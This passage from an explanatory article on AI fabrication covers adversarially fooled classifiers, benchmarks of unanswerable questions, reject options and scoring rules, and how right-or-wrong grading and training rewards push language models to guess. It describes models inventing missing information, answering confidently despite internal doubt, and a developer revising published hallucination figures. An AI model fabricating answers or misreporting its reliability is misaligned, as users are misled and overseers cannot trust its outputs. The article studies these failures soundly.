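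In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm to find images that classifiers label confidently but wrongly. The algorithm altered images at random and kept a change if it raised the network's confidence in some class. In fewer than 50 generations it produced images that looked nothing like digits but that a digit classifier labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. On AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012, regular patterns reached a median confidence of 88% after 5,000 generations, while images evolved pixel by pixel reached 22% after 20,000. These networks are now mainly of historical interest, and a deliberate search for failures doesn't measure how often they happen in ordinary use. The paper's main hypothesis, which is still useful, is that a classifier divides the whole input space among its classes, so the area it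 assigns to "starfish" can extend far beyond anything that resembles a starfish.

### Questions that have no answer

Language models can write "I don't know", and they do abstain on some test questions. *The Concern Around Saying AI 'Hallucinates'*, an August 2025 opinion article from United Nations University, overlooks this when it claims that they lack "an inherent mechanism for saying 'I don't know'". Ackermann and Emanuilov overlook it too. For language models, the closed set of answers more often comes from the task, such as a form that requires a date or a test in which every question has an answer.

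In version 1.1 of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), a system received a paragraph and a question, and the answer was always a stretch of text in the paragraph. A system could do well by picking the stretch that seemed most related to the question, without checking that it answered it. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) identifies this guarantee of an answer as one root cause of unreliable guesses.

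SQuAD 2.0 added 53,775 questions that its paragraphs do not answer and gave credit for abstaining on them. Crowdworkers wrote each question so that the paragraph contained a tempting wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting without naming it, then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is what the 1937 treaty was called, and the tempting wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

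The best system in the paper scored 85.8 on version 1.1 and 66.3 on version 2.0, on a scale that gives partial credit for overlapping words. Humans scored 89.5 on version 2.0, and a program that always abstained would have scored 48.9, because that percentage of the test questions had no answer. The tested systems had an output for "no answer" and had trained on unanswerable questions, but they still had to learn when to use that output. When the systems wrongly answered an unanswerable question, they gave exactly the tempting answer about half the time, and so did humans.

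*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests abstention more broadly. It combines 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and sorts the reasons for abstaining into six overlapping scenarios. In the table, the question about the dog is based on one from the benchmark, and the other examples are only illustrations.

| Scenario | Why a definite answer is wrong | Example |
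|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has established the answer | How many species have ever lived on Earth? |
| False premise | The question assumes something false | How did Galileo influence Aristotle? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Who is the world chess champion? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on the person | Is Rome nicer than Paris? |
| Underspecified context | The situation lacks a needed detail | My dog's dose is 5 mg per kg, so how much should I give her? |
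| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the user means | What is the population of Springfield? |

Kirichenko and colleagues count a response as an abstention if it avoids a definite answer, for example by asking for the dog's weight or pointing out the false premise. Their main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. Another language model judged the responses and matched human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little.

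The 20 tested models included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Size made almost no difference on average among Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which suggests that using a larger model of the same kind does not reliably fix the problem. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are not reliable estimates for current models.

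The benchmark's most surprising result is that models abstained 24% less on average after additional training to write out intermediate steps before they answer, even though this reasoning training improved their accuracy on questions with answers. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models from which their developers had made them. Each pair had the same architecture and pretraining, so differences should come from the reasoning training.

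The decline extended to mathematics and science, the subjects in which such models do best. For three of the datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything before the final question in ordinary problems. A problem that gives the price of a box of pencils and then asks what three boxes cost would lose the price. The reasoning models often invented the missing information and used it to solve the problem. With a reasoning limit of 4,096 tokens instead of 512, s1.1 was more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for o1 were mixed.

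The models often expressed doubt in their intermediate steps but not in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. If so, the models fail partly because they don't act on the problems they detect. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training biases the models towards definite answers. They found some support in Tülu 3, a series of models with a version released after each stage of post-training. Abstention got worse after the stage that rewarded answers a program could verify.

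### How to run the check

The check starts with a list of everything the system may output. For a classifier, this is the list of labels. For a language model, the instructions, any multiple-choice options and the required format limit what it may output. A form may also rule out giving no answer by requiring a date, or later software may replace "unknown" with a default value. If the list has no correct output for a realistic input, the framing is at fault whatever the model does.

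The next step is to collect inputs for which none of the definite answers is right, along with similar inputs that do have an answer. Without the second group, a system that always abstains would get a perfect score. *AbstentionBench* pairs each shortened mathematics problem with its original. For the SelfAware dataset, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) describes how three analysts reviewed 2,858 candidate questions and kept the 1,032 that all three considered unanswerable. A program then found the answerable questions closest in meaning to those.

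This review matters because some questions labeled unanswerable have answers. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 such questions from SQuAD 2.0 and found that 7 were answerable. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) examined 800 unanswerable questions from two datasets and found that some lacked an answer only because the dataset builders had not retrieved a web page containing it. A system that answers such a question correctly from another source has not fabricated anything, unless its task was to use only the supplied text.

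The difficulty of the inputs also affects the result. When Rajpurkar and colleagues replaced the crowdworkers' questions with automatically generated ones, the best score rose by at least 15 points, so an easy test can miss the fault. Similarly, Hein and colleagues' digit classifier had an average confidence of 0.46 on noise but 0.82 on handwritten letters, which look much more like digits. A classifier's test set should therefore include objects that resemble the known classes but don't belong to them, as well as unrelated objects, and a speech recogniser's should include silent recordings.

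The last step is to count the answers and record how confident they are. Suppose a system receives 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions, and abstains on 10 of the answerable ones and 30 of the unanswerable ones. Its recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstains, is 30%. Its precision, the share of its abstentions that are appropriate, is 30/40, or 75%. It also answered 70 unanswerable questions. A probability threshold could catch these answers if most have lower probabilities than the system's correct answers, but not if their probabilities are equally high. When probabilities are unavailable, one can count how many of the 70 answers include a warning or express doubt.

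Repeating the test with "none of these" added to the options, or with an instruction that the system may abstain, helps identify the cause. If the 70 answers fall to 10 while responses to the answerable questions are unaffected, the missing option or instruction caused most of the fabrication. If the number of answers barely changes, the system has a way to abstain but does not use it, and the cause is more likely its training or the model itself.

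### Rejecting answers below a threshold

The oldest repair is to withhold low-probability answers. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces it to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and c for abstaining. If the most probable answer has probability p, giving it carries an average penalty of 1 − p. Abstaining is better when 1 − p is greater than c, so Chow's rule is to answer only when p is greater than 1 − c.

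With c = 0.2, the system should answer only if p is above 0.8. It would abstain on the bicycle photograph when "cat" has a probability of 0.67, but answer when the larger logits raise this to 0.99995. The rule needs good probabilities, but they don't have to be exact. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold p falls. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) is therefore too strict in objecting that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which are impossible to obtain in practice. With a threshold of 0.8, estimating 0.96 instead of 0.88 does no harm, but estimating 0.96 instead of 0.5 makes the system answer when it should abstain. ReLU networks can make much larger errors far from their training data.

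Rejection also reduces coverage, the share of inputs that get an answer. Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 inputs, and a threshold rejects 150, including 70 it would have gotten wrong. Accuracy on the remaining 850 rises from 90% to 96.5%, but users lose 80 correct answers, and a person may have to handle all 150 rejected inputs. Hendrickx and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy at several rejection rates, because accuracy at a single rate doesn't show this trade-off.

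A system may need to withhold an answer because an input is ambiguous or because it is novel. An input is ambiguous if the known classes overlap there or the model family cannot separate them, and a confidence threshold can often catch it. Novel inputs are unlike the training data. An ordinary classifier learns how labels depend on inputs but not how common each sort of input is, so its probabilities don't reliably indicate novelty. A separate filter can estimate whether an input resembles the training data before it reaches the classifier. Developers can add this filter to any existing model, but it usually misses familiar inputs that the classifier is likely to get wrong. Training the classifier together with the component that rejects inputs can address this, but it requires a specially designed algorithm and sometimes complete retraining for each new rejection rate.

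### Adding an "unknown" class

Another fix is to collect examples of objects outside the classifier's known classes and train it to label them "unknown". The classifier can then abstain by giving that label, but Bendale and Boult point out that nobody can collect examples of every possible unknown object.

Nguyen and colleagues tested an "unknown" class by adding their unrecognisable images to the training set as a new class and retraining. The digit classifier did not improve. After 15 rounds the new class made up a quarter of the training set, but evolution still produced new images that the classifier labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. With the ImageNet classifier, a single round reduced the median confidence for newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. They suspect that artificial patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits. An "unknown" class therefore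 seems most useful when future unknown inputs resemble the collected examples and differ clearly from the known classes.

A related approach keeps the original classes and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over them when the input is unknown. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) does this with examples from other classes. Hein and colleagues use random noise, which they alter during training to find the versions that make the network most confident. This reduced their CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence on noise from 0.83 to 0.10, an even split among ten classes, without raising its error rate on ordinary test images. On pictures of house numbers, confidence fell from 0.80 to 0.26. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs are more like those in the training set, it stayed at 0.76. The theorem still applied, since multiplying noise images by a median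 factor of 45 raised confidence to 99.9%.

### Open-set methods

Open-set methods try to recognise unknown objects without examples of them. OpenMax, introduced by Bendale and Boult, replaces softmax in a trained network. For each class, it stores the average set of logits from correctly classified training images. Photographs of hammerheads usually produce fairly high scores for other sharks too, so the hammerhead average includes those scores. OpenMax measures how far a new image's logits are from the stored average and compares this distance with the largest distances in training. If the distance is unusually large, it moves some of the class's score to "unknown".

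This catches many images that score high for "hammerhead" but have the wrong pattern of scores for other classes. It can miss an unlisted shark species, whose pattern may be almost the same, so Bendale and Boult also apply a probability threshold.

Recognising unknown objects may not require a specialised method. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found in *Open-Set Recognition* that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes were also better at recognising unknown ones. They improved the accuracy of an ordinary classifier and used its largest logit, rather than its largest probability, to decide whether an object was unknown. This nearly matched or exceeded the best specialised methods on several benchmarks. Softmax gives the same probabilities for logits of 1, 0 and −1 as for −99, −100 and −101, but the largest logit distinguishes them. However, the largest logit can also grow as inputs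 move far from the training data, for the same reason that the probability does, so using it does not remove the problem with ReLU networks.

### Giving a language model permission to refuse

The easiest fix for a language model is an instruction that describes when to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues found that such an instruction increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without a significant loss of precision, but they doubt that it corrects the models' underlying difficulty in reasoning about uncertainty. The instruction helps only if the required format allows a refusal. For example, a date field must also accept "unknown".

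Developers can instead train a model on examples of good abstentions, but the examples need to cover the situations in which it should abstain. In the Tülu 3 series, training on sample answers and then on preference data, which mark some answers as better than others, improved abstention in most scenarios but made it worse for questions with missing context. Kirichenko and colleagues think the training data may have contained too few such questions. Adding more examples could help, but too many could teach a model to refuse questions it can answer. The improvement also may not last if later training counts every refusal as a failure.

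## Checking whether training and scoring reward a guess

A model that can abstain may still guess if guessing scores higher. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average, and an abstention scores none. Even guessing someone's birthday at random, with p = 1/365, has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the possible answers.

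### One test, scored two ways

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both reliably answer the same 50 correctly. On the other 50, each model's best guess is right 20% of the time on average. The first model always guesses and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. The second abstains on those 50 and gets 50 right and none wrong. Right-or-wrong scoring gives the first model 60 points and the second 50, although only the first fabricated answers and it can reliably answer no more questions than the second. If the test also deducts a point for each wrong answer, the first model's score falls to 20 and the second's stays at 50.

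Kalai and colleagues report 2025 results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Accuracy alone puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses one point, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. A program that always abstained would score 0 and beat both, so a penalised score should also be read alongside accuracy. The two models differ in more than their willingness to guess, so the comparison doesn't show that scoring caused the difference in their results.

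Kalai and colleagues also reviewed how ten popular benchmarks score abstentions. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know": GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, the hardest level of MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates responses from 1 to 10, but its rubric suggests that "I don't know" may get a lower rating than a "fair" response containing a fabrication. Language models also grade several of the other benchmarks, and they sometimes accept a wrong guess as correct.

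Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and guessing does not do the same harm in all of them. SWE-bench, for example, runs software tests on a proposed code fix, and a fix that fails those tests is a different problem from a false statement that a reader cannot check. But the review supports the paper's point that adding a few hallucination tests is not enough. A model that abstains more would score better on those tests but lose points on most of the other benchmarks.

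### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions state a confidence target, t. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average:

p − (1 − p)k

For answering to become worthwhile exactly when p passes t, this expression must equal zero at p = t. So t = (1 − t)k, and the penalty is:

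k = t/(1 − t)

The penalty is 0.5/0.5 = 1 for t = 0.5, 0.75/0.25 = 3 for t = 0.75, and 0.9/0.1 = 9 for t = 0.9. The September 2025 preprint gives 2 for t = 0.75, but by its own formula a penalty of 2 corresponds to t = 2/3. Setting t = 0 removes the penalty and gives ordinary right-or-wrong scoring. The proposal is equivalent to Chow's rule with an abstention loss of c = 1 − t.

To see how the target changes the best strategy, suppose the 50 uncertain questions in the earlier test consist of 10 on which the best guess has a 60% chance of being right and 40 on which it has a 10% chance. The average is still 20%. The expected scores are:

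| Strategy | Right | Wrong | Abstained | t = 0 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 20 | −60 | −300 |
| Answer if more than 50% confident | 56 | 4 | 40 | 56 | 52 | 44 | 20 |
| Answer only if certain | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Each strategy is best for at least one target, so a model cannot choose well unless the instructions state the penalty. Some older hallucination tests deduct points for errors, but Kalai and colleagues note that most leave the penalty out of the instructions. Some human exams state it, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. When the target is stated, a single model can be best in every column by abstaining whenever its chance of being right is below t. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. A tester can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates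 at several targets, without asking the model for a numerical probability.

The same calculation works for any scoring rule or training reward. If a right answer scores R, a wrong answer W and an abstention A, guessing raises the expected score whenever the probability of being right is above (A − W)/(R − W). Right-or-wrong scoring gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so the threshold is 0 and any guess that might be right raises the expected score. If the threshold is well below the reliability users need, the rule rewards fabrication.

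### How a score affects the model

Benchmark scores affect models indirectly, when developers use them to choose between versions or training methods. Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. A right-or-wrong scoring rule does affect a model directly when developers also use it as the reward in reinforcement learning, because this training makes outputs with higher rewards more likely.

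*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) argues that a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else fails to teach abstention to search agents, which are models that look up information before answering. The paper uses GRPO, an algorithm that makes several attempts at a question and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose one of eight attempts is right, four are wrong and three are abstentions. The average reward is 0.125. The right answer scores 0.875 above it, so training makes that answer more likely. The wrong answers and the abstentions all score 0.125 below it, so training discourages them equally. If none of the attempts is right, all eight rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the question, not even that abstaining is better than a false answer.

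With a one-point penalty for errors, the average in the same example is −0.375. The abstentions are now 0.375 above average and the wrong answers 0.625 below, so training encourages the model to abstain. (GRPO usually rescales these differences, but their signs stay the same.)

A right-or-wrong reward can also damage calibration. Suppose a pretrained model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B 0.4, and each is right that often. The logarithmic penalty used in pretraining is lowest at these values. Under a right-or-wrong reward, if the model picks A with probability a, its average reward is 0.6a + 0.4(1 − a), which is highest when a = 1. Training therefore pushes the model towards always picking A, although A is wrong 40% of the time. Developers usually limit how far reinforcement learning can move a model from its starting point, so the shift may be only partial.

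GPT-4's loss of calibration fits this pattern. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the average gap between confidence and accuracy on multiple-choice questions grew from 0.7 percentage points after pretraining to 7.4 after post-training. This result comes from an older model, and it is not a clean test of right-or-wrong rewards because GPT-4's post-training relied heavily on human ratings.

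Human ratings can also reward guesses. A rater who cannot check a date may prefer a specific one to "I don't know". If most raters do, a reward model trained to predict their choices will score invented dates above abstentions, and reinforcement learning will then favour the dates. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the people who rated text for post-training datasets were biased against expressions of uncertainty.

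Fine-tuning on sample answers can cause fabrication without any reward for guessing. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a mix of questions whose answers it mostly knew from pretraining and questions whose answers it did not know. It learned the unfamiliar answers more slowly, and as it learned them it made more errors on other questions. Kalai and colleagues describe the pattern as hallucination falling and then rising, which suggests stopping the training early. The errors may increase because the unfamiliar examples train the model to give answers that its existing knowledge does not support. The sample answers can all be true, so checking them for factual errors would not reveal the problem.

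### When a familiar name suppresses a refusal

Post-training can also make refusal the default, but the mechanism that overrides this default may respond to the wrong thing. Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from 2024. The paper studies features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognisable concepts. One group of features was active by default and promoted refusal. Another became active for well-known names and suppressed the first group.

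When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered basketball. When they asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, it declined to answer. They then activated the features for known names, and the model answered that Batkin plays chess. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the features changed the answer.

The same failure can occur without intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The researchers suggest that his familiar name suppressed the model's refusal even though it could not supply a correct title. They studied only one model in detail, and their methods capture only part of its computation, so other models may work differently. But the finding is a reason to test obscure questions about famous people as well as questions about unknown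 people, because a model may reliably abstain on unknown names and still fabricate details about famous ones.

### Current rates

Published fabrication rates are hard to compare because developers define them differently. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports three measures in its AA-Omniscience benchmark of factual questions. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The net score, as Artificial Analysis (2025) defined it at launch, adds a point for each right answer, deducts one for each wrong answer and gives 0 for an abstention, on a scale from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. It therefore measures how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't answer correctly, not how often its answers are wrong overall.

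In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of the benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. These figures imply that about 22% of its responses were wrong and 10% were partial answers or abstentions, which gives a hallucination rate of about 69%. An earlier copy of the first version, *AA-Omniscience*, ranks GPT-5.5 first for accuracy but third for net score. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party digest of a 2026 Anthropic system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks), gives figures for Claude Mythos Preview on 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's internal set of difficult questions. The table applies the same measures to these models and to the two from 2025, with missing values calculated from the published ones.

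| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | 33% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 100Q-Hard | 60% | 27% | 13% | 33 | 68% |
| GPT-5.5, AA-Omniscience v1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |

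The tests differ in difficulty, so only the two SimpleQA rows are directly comparable. Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

A model that knows little can still have a low hallucination rate if it abstains on nearly everything it does not know. In a later copy of version 1, Artificial Analysis lists the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. On version 1.1, it lists the lowest rate, 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, but that model's net score is not among the top three, so it can have answered at most about half the questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, with a higher hallucination rate of 11%.

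Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, shows why accuracy alone can mislead. On factual questions without outside sources, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. It would therefore score higher on a test that credits only right answers, but its net score is slightly lower, though within the margin of error.

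OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra are harder to interpret. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the launch announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI changed these to 2% and 9.4%, then restored the original values. OpenAI said that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, but a change of that size halved Astra's rate. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card barely describes the internal hallucination test and omits the number of questions.

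OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one test built from conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. It measures how often a new response contains any error and how often it repeats the reported one. OpenAI expects these rates to be much higher than in ordinary use because the test selects error-prone conversations. The measures do not separate correct answers from abstentions, so a model could improve on them either by being more accurate or by making fewer claims.

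### Rewarding abstention in training

Researchers have begun to penalise wrong answers in training rewards. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a common version that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. A model that maximises this reward answers when its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), so λ = 3 sets a confidence target of 0.75. The paper's own method trains a model to follow different targets. The paper reports competitive calibration and largely unchanged general abilities across several benchmarks and model sizes.

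Another option is to leave the reward for a wrong answer at 0 and give abstentions a small positive reward. With a reward of 0.3, guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 30%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate abstention rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *TIAR* (2026) cites work by Wei and colleagues in which separate rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions reduced hallucination compared with right-or-wrong rewards.

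The main drawback of explicitly rewarding abstention is that models abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) notes that this reward reduces hallucination but makes models refuse questions they could answer, which lowers accuracy. GRPO can make the excess abstention hard to reverse. If a model abstains on all eight attempts at a question, every reward equals the average, so training gives it no signal to start answering again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) is about this kind of collapse and ways to repair it.

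A fixed reward also treats all abstentions alike, although some are better justified than others. Abstaining is sensible when the model's other attempts at the question are mostly wrong, but if they are mostly right, the model has probably missed a chance to answer. For systems that answer from retrieved documents, *CalibraRL* (2026) therefore adjusts the abstention reward according to how often the other attempts are right. *To Answer or to Abstain* instead uses a version of the model that never abstains to estimate each question's difficulty before this training begins, and also adjusts the reward as training proceeds.

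These results support part of the incentive explanation, because changing the reward changes how often models guess. But the experiments mostly use questions whose answers a program can check. A biography or a legal summary contains many claims, and a model can leave out or qualify a detail it is uncertain about. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that classifying responses as right, wrong or "I don't know" does not capture this.

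### Would new scoring change behaviour outside tests?

Better benchmarks alone would probably not be enough to stop models from guessing. Pretrained models fabricate before anyone scores them on a benchmark, as the bounds for missing facts predict. Developers can also reduce guessing while right-or-wrong benchmarks remain dominant, as the drop in errors from o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini suggests. Anthropic already reports net scores, yet Mythos 5.1 guesses more than Mythos 5. These cases show that benchmark scoring is only one influence on guessing, but they do not refute the incentive explanation, since developers balance many goals.

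Confidence targets also depend on instructions that ordinary users don't write. A model could learn to abstain when a prompt mentions a penalty and still guess when it doesn't. A developer could add a default target to the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation, but would have to choose its value. A wrong drug dose can do far more harm than a wrong film date, and Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match penalties to the harm in each application. They defend explicit targets as a fair way to compare models even if the chosen values are somewhat arbitrary. That is a reasonable argument for better tests, but it doesn't show that models will behave the same way in ordinary use.

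A confidence target also does not help if the model's confidence is wrong. Suppose a model is 95% confident in a set of answers, but only half are right. At t = 0.9, where a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, the model will give all of them and lose an average of 4 points per question (0.5 − 0.5 × 9 = −4). A penalty used in training could correct this confidence over time, but a penalty stated only in a test's instructions can only expose the problem. Search does not remove the incentive to guess either, because a right-or-wrong grader still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

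To find out whether scoring explains a system's guesses, a tester can ask the same questions with no stated target and with targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions each time. If wrong answers fall sharply as the target rises while most right answers remain, the model has a usable estimate of its own reliability but guesses by default. A standing instruction may then be enough, if it also works on questions worded as users would ask them. If wrong answers barely fall, either the target has little effect on the model's answers or the model assigns high confidence to false ones. If versions from before and after each stage of post-training are available, running the same test on them can show which stage made guessing more common.

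## Checking whether an image system is asked for detail its input does not contain

Scoring answers only as right or wrong rewards guessing a date over answering "I don't know". An image system usually cannot abstain, because it must give every pixel a value even where the input does not determine one. Depending on its training, it fills those areas with a blur or with sharp detail that may be false.

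Reconstruction means recovering an image from indirect or damaged data, such as a blurred photograph or MRI signals. It is an inverse problem because the camera or scanner turns an image into a measurement, and the software has to work backwards. Often several images fit the same measurement.

The smallest example has two unknown pixel values and one measurement, their sum: y = x1 + x2 = 4. The images (3, 1) and (1, 3) both fit. The measurement gives no information about the difference between the two values, so if a system outputs (3, 1), the difference of 2 comes from its prior, which is its set of assumptions about what images look like. The system may learn these assumptions from training images, or engineers may write them by hand.

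If H is the measuring process, so that y = Hx, the null space of H is the set of all changes v for which Hv = 0. In the example, these are the changes of the form (t, −t), so adding (−2, 2) to (3, 1) gives (1, 3) and leaves the sum at 4. Every image is the sum of a part that the measurement determines and a part in the null space. For (3, 1), these are (2, 2) and (1, −1).

In practice, null spaces are large. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a 256 × 256 MRI image, which has 65,536 values. If the scanner takes a quarter as many measurements to save time, the null space has 49,152 dimensions. A good prior rules out most of the images that fit the measurements, because most of them look nothing like a brain, but it may not rule out either of two brain images that differ only in a small lesion.

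### A blurred average or a sharp guess

Suppose a pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the measurement does not show which. Outputting 0.5 always gives a squared error of 0.25. A system that picks 0 or 1 at random is right half the time and off by 1 otherwise, so its average squared error is 0.5. Training that minimises squared error therefore favours 0.5, and across a whole image such averages look like blur. Blur hints to the user that detail is missing, whereas a randomly picked value looks equally real whether it is right or wrong.

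Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, prove that this conflict is general. They define distortion as the average difference between outputs and originals. Perceptual quality is how closely an algorithm's outputs, taken as a set, resemble real images. One way to measure it is to ask how often the best possible judge could tell an output from a real image, where 50% is no better than a coin toss. For the single pixel the figures are:

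| Output | Average squared error | Best judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 0.5 half the time, otherwise 0 or 1 at random | 0.375 | 75% |
| Always 1 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 0 or 1 at random | 0.5 | 50% |

No method can achieve an error of 0.25 while leaving the judge right only half the time. Blau and Michaeli show that, for any measure of distortion, the best achievable realism never gets worse as the permitted distortion rises. The tradeoff curve is also convex, so a very accurate algorithm must give up a lot of realism to become slightly more accurate. They also show that perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum squared error. Sampling from the images that fit the measurement, in proportion to their probability, gives perfect realism at exactly twice the minimum, as in the change from 0.25 to 0.5. If the measurement determines the image, the minimum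 error is zero and perfect realism adds no error.

In a comparison of 16 super-resolution algorithms that enlarge pictures fourfold, none was among both the most accurate and the most realistic. The most realistic ones had nearly double the squared error of the most accurate.

Realism alone is not evidence that an image is faithful to its input. Blau and Michaeli point out that a program could reach perfect perceptual quality by ignoring its input and returning unrelated real photographs. The trade-off between realism and faithfulness also arises in compression. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes how Blau and Michaeli added a realism requirement to Shannon's theory of the least distortion possible at a given file size. A decoder that must produce a realistic picture from a very small file must add detail that the file does not contain.

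In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) derive a related limit for uncertainty, which they define as the spread of the errors for a given measurement. Their definition of realism is stricter because it compares outputs with real images separately for each measurement. Under this definition, perfect realism requires at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the problem, because the true image and a perfectly realistic output are like two independent draws from the same set of candidates, so their spreads add.

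In one of their examples, a value with variance 1 reaches the system with added noise of variance 1. The inherent uncertainty is 0.5. Uncertainty rises to 0.57 when the outputs' divergence from real values is 0.5, to 0.71 when the divergence is 0.1, and to 1 when it is zero, so it rises fastest as the outputs approach full realism. Experiments on super-resolution and on filling in missing parts of pictures showed the same pattern. However, uncertainty is hard to estimate for whole images, so the researchers used an upper bound instead, and they did not count false details. The experiments therefore support the trade-off between realism and uncertainty but do not give a rate of fabrication.

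### Tumours that appear and vanish

The problem is worse when training rewards realism more than agreement with the input. Distribution matching trains a system to produce outputs that, as a set, resemble real examples, but it does not require each output to be right for its input. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) do this with two networks. A discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, and a generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

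Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, tested what this does to brain scans. They translated Flair MRI images into T1 images, which show the same tissue with different contrast. They used 1,700 slices from BRATS2013, a synthetic dataset in which every Flair slice has a matching T1 slice. Half the slices contained tumours. They built training sets from 1,400 slices and kept 300 for testing, of which 53% had tumours.

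They trained three kinds of model. CycleGAN learns from unpaired images, so its discriminator only checks whether an output looks like some T1 scan. A second network translates the output back, and training penalises any difference from the original Flair image. The conditional GAN learns from matched pairs, and its discriminator receives the source image along with the output. The third model has no discriminator and minimises the L1 loss, the average absolute difference between each output pixel and the matching pixel of the real T1 scan.

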